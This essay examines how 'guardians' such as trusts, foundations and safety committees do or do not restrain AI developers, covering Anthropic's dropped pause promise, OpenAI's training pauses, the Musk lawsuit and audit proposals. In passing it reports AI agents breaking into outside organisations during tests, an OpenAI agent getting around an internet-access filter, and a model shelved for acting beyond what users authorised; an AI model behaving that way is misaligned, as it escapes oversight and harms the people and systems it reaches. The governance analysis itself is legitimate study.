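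### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans for improving safety and published reports on the risks of the company's models.

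This decision fits the theory of drift best of the seven. Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when its models were more powerful and its rivals were close.

But Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone, its rivals would cancel out the benefit. Hart and Zingales consider a company with one dirtier competitor and leave open whether it is acceptable "to do bad things yourself if others would do them anyway". They also show that competition does not always favour the dirty option, because in a market with many similar companies, profits can become so thin that doing the right thing costs very little. The leading AI developers are few and expect huge profits, so they are not in that position.

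The trust could not have stopped the new policy through the board, because its appointees did not become a majority until 14 April, seven weeks later. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. If they objected, they have not said so publicly.

Anthropic also did not restore the promise once the trust had its majority. thezvi reads the company's October filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also says that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Directors who accept that plan will find it hard to argue for a pause that competitors do not share.

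### The dispute with the Pentagon

That same week in February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

The Pentagon set a deadline and threatened penalties. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of military work. Anthropic went to court over the label.

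Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200m, a small amount for a company of its size, but Anthropic could not know how far the government would go. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious commercial risk for a principle. It is much weaker evidence of the trust's influence, because Amodei announced and defended the decision, and no trustee is known to have pushed him towards it.

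Anthropic's restraint in February also complicates the idea that indispensable founders cause drift. A founder who is hard to replace can resist a customer as well as a board. That restraint may have depended on Amodei's convictions. If so, it is reassuring only as long as he holds those convictions and keeps his job.

Anthropic's stand may also have had commercial benefits, because some customers and researchers prefer a company that limits military use. Anthropic was refusing particular uses of a model it already sold and did not have to give up a release, which would more directly test whether the trust serves its purpose.

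### Pauses after the July incidents

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured hacking tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted hacking evaluations run by outsiders and paused for several weeks some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day. The pause may have delayed later models, but it did not stop Anthropic from selling new ones.

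OpenAI faced a more serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model so far.

Another failure followed within weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which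 OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

This pause was broader than the one in August, and OpenAI did not promise to end it by a certain date. A company that cared only about releasing models quickly would have tried a more limited pause.

However, all these pauses came after something had gone wrong. Any company has good reasons to stop a product that is breaking into other people's computers, because it could face lawsuits, lose customers and attract investigators. California's attorney general was already investigating OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises an article in which Tallarita argues that the best hope for private governance of AI safety is "to strike an alliance with the profit motive". After the July incidents, safety and profit probably already favoured the same decision, so a board elected by shareholders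 might have ordered similar pauses.

The best evidence that a guardian has restrained OpenAI is still Zico Kolter's testimony that his committee formally asked for two delays. But he testified before these pauses, so he could not have been referring to them, and it is still unknown how much OpenAI lost from the two delays.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

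OpenAI held back a finished or nearly finished product before it could harm the public, which was closer to the decision that guardians exist to make. But the safety problem was also a product flaw that might have lost OpenAI customers. A business that asks an agent to tidy up its accounts does not want it to move money without being asked.

The Safety and Security Committee had the authority to halt this release, but there is no public evidence that it used that authority. If it had, OpenAI would have had some reason to disclose it, since critics had called the nonprofit's control illusory. But OpenAI might also have preferred not to disclose that its managers needed to be overruled.

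OpenAI's next decision about the model may be more informative. If it releases a version of GPT-6.1 Astra while it is short of its revenue target, outsiders will want to know what has changed in the tests. If it keeps the model back for another six months, there will be a much stronger case that something other than profit is guiding the decision.

### Meta delayed a model too

In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta has no trust or foundation that could have insisted on the delay.

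When a company delays a dangerous model, that is weak evidence that its guardians work, because managers may also delay to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation. Suppose that companies with effective guardians would delay such a model 90% of the time, and companies without them 70% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company's guardians were effective should raise that to only about 56% after seeing a delay. These percentages are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever companies without effective guardians would also often delay dangerous models.

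A better test would compare how often, and for how long, mission-driven and conventional developers hold back equally dangerous models, but there are too few developers to do this properly. OpenAI's models may have needed more pauses because they were more capable or because its security was worse. Companies also report their own reasons for delays, and a developer whose model is late for technical reasons would rather attribute the delay to caution. This applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to Meta.

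Guardians would clearly have made a difference if they had stopped a model release that managers wanted, but none of the seven decisions is known to have happened that way.

### Could guardians work without being seen?

Defenders of guardians can reply that a good safeguard rarely has to be used, because managers who expect the committee to reject a risky model may fix or drop it before the committee meets. The delays that followed the committee's requests for information lend this some support. OpenAI's managers may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because they knew the committee would reject it.

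This works only if managers believe the guardians would act. A threat to dismiss Altman would not be very convincing after 2023, but a threat to delay a model might be.

Anthropic's trust poses a weaker threat to managers. It cannot block a model itself. It elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who could cast the deciding vote. But Boston 25 News reports that appointing or removing the fourth requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis concludes that the trustees may therefore be unable to remove a majority of the board.

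Guardians could also restrain a company by choosing cautious leaders whom they would never need to overrule. This may become important in future, but it explains little so far. Altman was running OpenAI long before most of its current guardians arrived, and the 2023 board took him back under pressure. Amodei had led Anthropic for more than two years when the trust was created.

It is hard to disprove that guardians deter reckless decisions, because guardians who deter all of them look much like guardians who do nothing. One way to tell them apart is to see whether a company's decisions change when its guardians do. Paul Christiano, who had warned publicly about losing control of AI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in mid-September, and the broad training pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both followed within about two weeks. His arrival may have contributed, but the security failure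 of 20 September, which came in between, explains the pause at least as well.

The change to Anthropic's pausing policy is harder to reconcile with deterrence. Managers who feared the trustees' disapproval would be unlikely to propose dropping the promise to pause, so Anthropic's managers either expected the trustees to agree or did not think the trustees' objections would matter. If the trustees did agree, they may have independently concluded that pausing would achieve nothing unless other companies paused too, or they may have got used to thinking like the company they were meant to watch.

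## How can guardians be held to account without losing their independence?

If Anthropic's trustees have started to think like the company they oversee, someone else has to notice and be able to act. Investors are the obvious candidates because they have money at stake and can afford lawyers. But investors who can punish guardians for carelessness can also punish them for caution, so it matters who else could hold guardians to account.

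### Who can take a guardian to court?

Members of the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to people merely because the mission would help them or the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance profit against the mission, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth at least $2m are also enough.

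A listing therefore changes who can sue. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852bn, a 2% stake would be worth about $17bn, and few of its investors own that much. A 2% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $40bn at a valuation of $2tn, but since the listing, shareholders have needed only $2m of stock to sue, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. A campaign group could raise that much, and so could a competitor that wanted to cause trouble.

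Winning would be much harder, because Delaware's test for directors is lenient. Directors must have no personal interest in the decision, but owning shares does not by itself count as one. A director with a fortune in Anthropic stock could approve a risky release and still meet the test. Variant adds that a successful plaintiff can win an order to change course but no money, so shareholders have little reason to pay for the case. Variant also found that no court had held a company to its public benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first American statute.

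Shareholders also depend on the directors for evidence. At least every two years, the board must tell them what public-benefit objectives and measures of progress it chose, what the facts show and how well it thinks the company has done. A company's charter or bylaws can require it to publish these reports, produce them more often or have an outsider certify its performance. Anthropic now has so many shareholders that it would struggle to keep a report private even without such a requirement.

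Charities have a stronger supervisor, the state attorney general. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. He could challenge the guardians' decision without giving investors any power over them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a similar role at OpenAI, which they reinforced in the 2025 settlement. Morley and colleagues mention no public official who could enforce Anthropic's trust, only the company itself and large, long-standing shareholders.

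### What did Musk's lawsuit decide?

Musk gave OpenAI $38m in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to make OpenAI return more than $130bn to its nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The first claim was therefore timely only if the harm occurred after August 2021, and the second only if it occurred after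 August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

The case was decided on a time limit, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company OpenAI had formed with Microsoft, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but the court did not need to decide whether they were right. The verdict does not support the claim OpenAI's lawyer made afterward, that the company had been faithful to its mission. Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and would appeal. His description is partly fair, but a time limit is still a legal rule, and the judge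 said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

Time limits on lawsuits make gradual drift from a company's mission especially hard to stop. A company might create a subsidiary one year, sell part of it the next and rewrite its charter five years later. Someone who sues over the first step may be able to show little harm, but by the time a pattern is clear, it may be too late to challenge the steps that mattered most. An official who meets the company regularly, as California's attorney general can meet OpenAI, has a better chance of objecting in time.

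It also matters who sues. Musk had founded a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival's complaint can be correct, but if only very rich people can afford to enforce a mission, many who try will have other motives.

### When does a kill switch help?

A kill switch lets investors act without persuading a judge. Fried and Reiter expect it to deter guardians from doing too much and, if that fails, to let investors remove them. But investors can also use it against guardians who are right.

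Suppose managers make 1,000 proposals, of which 2%, or 20, are dangerous. The guardians veto 60% of the dangerous ones, which is 12. They also mistakenly veto 5% of the 980 harmless ones, which is 49. About four in five of their vetoes are therefore mistakes, even though they wave through 95% of harmless proposals. Whether such guardians are worth having depends on how much harm the 12 good vetoes prevent. Their average value per proposal is

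p × s × H − (1 − p) × f × C,

where p is the share of proposals that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the guardians veto, H is the harm each justified veto avoids, f is the share of harmless proposals they veto by mistake, and C is the cost of each mistake. Let C be $50bn, including benefits the public loses as well as profit. All these figures are invented.

Now suppose investors have a kill switch and use it to cancel 80% of the mistaken vetoes but also half of the justified ones. They would cancel some justified vetoes because they would bear only part of the harm those vetoes prevent, like the shareholders of the $1tn company in the earlier example.

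| Harm avoided by each justified veto | Value per proposal without a switch | Value per proposal with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000bn | $12bn − $2.45bn = $9.55bn | $6bn − $0.49bn = $5.51bn |
| $100bn | $1.2bn − $2.45bn = −$1.25bn | $0.6bn − $0.49bn = $0.11bn |

In both rows, the switch saves $1.96bn per proposal by cancelling mistakes, but it also gives up some protection. When the harm is $1,000bn, the lost protection is worth $6bn, so the switch is a net loss. When the harm is $100bn, the lost protection is worth only $0.6bn, and the switch changes the guardians' net value from negative to slightly positive. The savings equal the lost protection when the harm is about $327bn.

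Competition can move a company from the first row to the second. If rivals would cause 90% of the harm anyway, a veto that appears to prevent $1,000bn of damage prevents only $100bn. Guardians should then be easier to remove, even if their judgement is unchanged, because their good decisions achieve less while their mistakes cost as much as before. A law that restrained every developer would have the opposite effect, because a veto would no longer simply hand the business to a rival. Such a law might also leave fewer dangerous proposals for guardians to catch.

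Investors' accuracy matters as much as the size of the harm. If investors still cancelled 80% of mistaken vetoes but only 10% of justified ones, the switch would raise the guardians' value in both rows, to $10.31bn and $0.59bn. For a $1,000bn harm, the switch helps as long as investors cancel fewer than about 16% of justified vetoes. A company could try to improve investors' accuracy by making them wait several months before voting, to give the guardians time to publish their evidence.

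It could also let investors remove a guardian without choosing the replacement. OpenAI's other shareholders already have a limited power to remove the company's directors, and the Foundation would fill the empty seats. Investors could use such a power to remove an incompetent guardian, but they would gain much less by removing one for being cautious, because the successor might be just as cautious.

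The model leaves out some important effects. It treats each veto separately, but a real kill switch ends the guardians' powers, so using it to undo one mistaken veto would also remove protection against every later danger. Guardians may also veto less because they fear the switch. Fried and Reiter welcome that when it prevents overreach, but fear could also discourage justified vetoes, and outsiders would not see the vetoes that guardians decided against. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warns of an extreme case in which stockholders can overturn anything they dislike, and the guardians would have no value if stockholders cancelled every veto.

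### Who appoints, who removes and who checks?

A kill switch gives investors the power of removal, but other designs give it to somebody else or rely on outside checks.

| Design | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully insulated guardians | Existing guardians | Existing guardians | An attorney general, if the guardians run a charity |
| Guardians with a kill switch | Existing guardians | A supermajority of stockholders | Stockholders |
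| Central-bank model | An outside public body | The appointing body, only for misconduct or neglect | The legislature and public, using published reasons |
| Mandatory board safety committee | Shareholders, when they elect directors | Shareholders | Periodic audits |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, or its guardians if they control the contract | Whoever controls the contract | The public, if the evaluators can publish |
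| Audits required by law | Depends on the law | The company cannot cancel the audit itself | Regulators, and the public if it sees the results |

Central banks are a useful comparison because governments have tried to make them both independent and accountable. Independence matters because politicians may want low interest rates before an election even if inflation follows. In the United States, the president nominates governors of the Federal Reserve, the Senate confirms them, and a full term lasts 14 years. The Federal Reserve Act lets a president remove governors only "for cause", which lawyers have usually taken to mean misconduct or neglect rather than disagreement over policy. The Fed publishes its interest-rate votes and the minutes of its meetings, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

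Anthropic's trustees have much less security. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say ensures that their peers reevaluate them frequently. This lets the other trustees easily drop someone who is incompetent, but also someone who is merely difficult. A single long term would protect a trustee who often disagreed with the rest. But the owner must not be able to change the rules during that term, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

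Removal for cause also needs a neutral judge. In 2025 Donald Trump tried to dismiss a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied, and critics accused him of looking for a pretext to gain control of interest rates. Founders or investors who disliked a guardian's vetoes might also look for a pretext, so an arbitrator or court would be better placed to decide whether the guardian had done anything wrong.

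The comparison with the Fed is imperfect because inflation can be checked against a 2% target, while nobody can measure whether AI is benefiting humanity. A rule that guardians can be removed only for cause would also protect one who was honest, hard-working and consistently wrong, which is how Fried and Reiter's double trouble could arise. Fixed terms would eventually remove that guardian, but the error would remain if the successor were chosen by like-minded colleagues rather than by elected politicians, as at the Fed.

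Guardians appointed by an outside body could become dependent on it. If the American government had appointed Anthropic's guardians, they might have found it hard to support the company when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Splitting the appointments between several outside bodies would make it harder for any one of them to control the guardians, though the guardians might then disagree more often. Any method of appointment still depends partly on the character of the people chosen. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calling the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

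### Published reasons and narrower vetoes

Guardians could publish the reasons for their decisions without giving anyone new power over them. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, which outsiders know about only because Zico Kolter testified about them. The committee could issue a short statement after every major release decision, giving its vote and main reasons but leaving out details that would help criminals.

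These statements would need to cover approvals as well as vetoes, because guardians mostly let a company drift from its mission by approving things. If the committee wrote in March that a model needed a certain safeguard and in September approved a more powerful one without it, critics could ask why. Guardians may learn to write bland statements, as many public bodies do, but even these would record that they made the decision.

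Outsiders also have to know who made a decision. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's committee can halt the release. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement that such decisions at Anthropic go to the board. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the directors chosen by the trust could say that nobody had asked them whether to release it.

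Variant proposes giving the guardians a veto over a short list of actions and stating exactly when it applies. For example, guardians could block a release if the model had not passed a named safety evaluation. A court could then check whether the condition was met and whether the company went ahead regardless. Variant, itself an investment firm, says investors also accept a limited veto more readily than an open-ended one.

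The list of vetoes has to be drafted thoroughly. The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, required a two-thirds vote for certain changes, but a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada with a simple majority because the rule did not mention such a move. Like capability thresholds, a narrow veto also fails to cover dangers that nobody listed. A company could therefore let guardians use the listed vetoes immediately but require them to publish detailed reasons whenever they block anything else.

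### Committees, evaluators and auditors

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want state law to require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee on its board, modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would consult specialists inside and outside the company, recommend rules for managing risk and require periodic audits. Fan and Nguyen accept that the committee would cost young companies money they need for building models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

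The law's main advantage is that it would apply to companies that would never have appointed guardians voluntarily, so a cautious startup would be less likely to lose business to another. But the proposal covers only startups, which excludes Google and Meta. The committee could only recommend rules to the full board, and shareholders could replace its members at the next election. It would give directors better information but not independence from investors.

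Finding suitable members could also be difficult, because many experts in AI safety have worked for the leading developers or hope to. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, might publish a list of candidates, but a list kept by investors would not reassure anyone worried about investors' influence. AI safety also lacks standards as settled as the accounting standards that audit committees rely on, so two competent safety committees could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

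Outside evaluators working inside AI companies would give guardians information that does not come from managers. Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to it. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training and internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

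Outside evaluators may soften their criticism if they think the company might dismiss them. The guardians could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluators and signing the contract themselves, so that managers could not end it. The evaluators could also help hold the guardians to account if they were free to publish each year how many serious warnings they had given the guardians and how many had led to action. The public would then have some evidence of whether the guardians were doing too little.

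Auditors usually check afterward whether a company did what it promised. Marquis wants AI companies that are PBCs to publish detailed annual reports and have independent experts verify both the data and the company's governance. He also wants each company to have a chief ethics officer who can halt a product and has direct access to the board. That officer would know the company better than any auditor, but would need protection from being fired by the managers whose products the officer might halt.

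A law can prevent a company from cancelling an audit when the results become embarrassing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Illinois lawmakers have also considered outside audits. Rules like these apply even to companies without guardians, and they don't give investors a new way to remove guardians at companies that have them. Their value depends on how much the public gets to read and on who picks the auditor, because an auditor who wants the company's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

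The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the leading developers than any one company's guardians could. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. But it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law. Unless the auditor's findings were public, outsiders might not know that it had found a problem.
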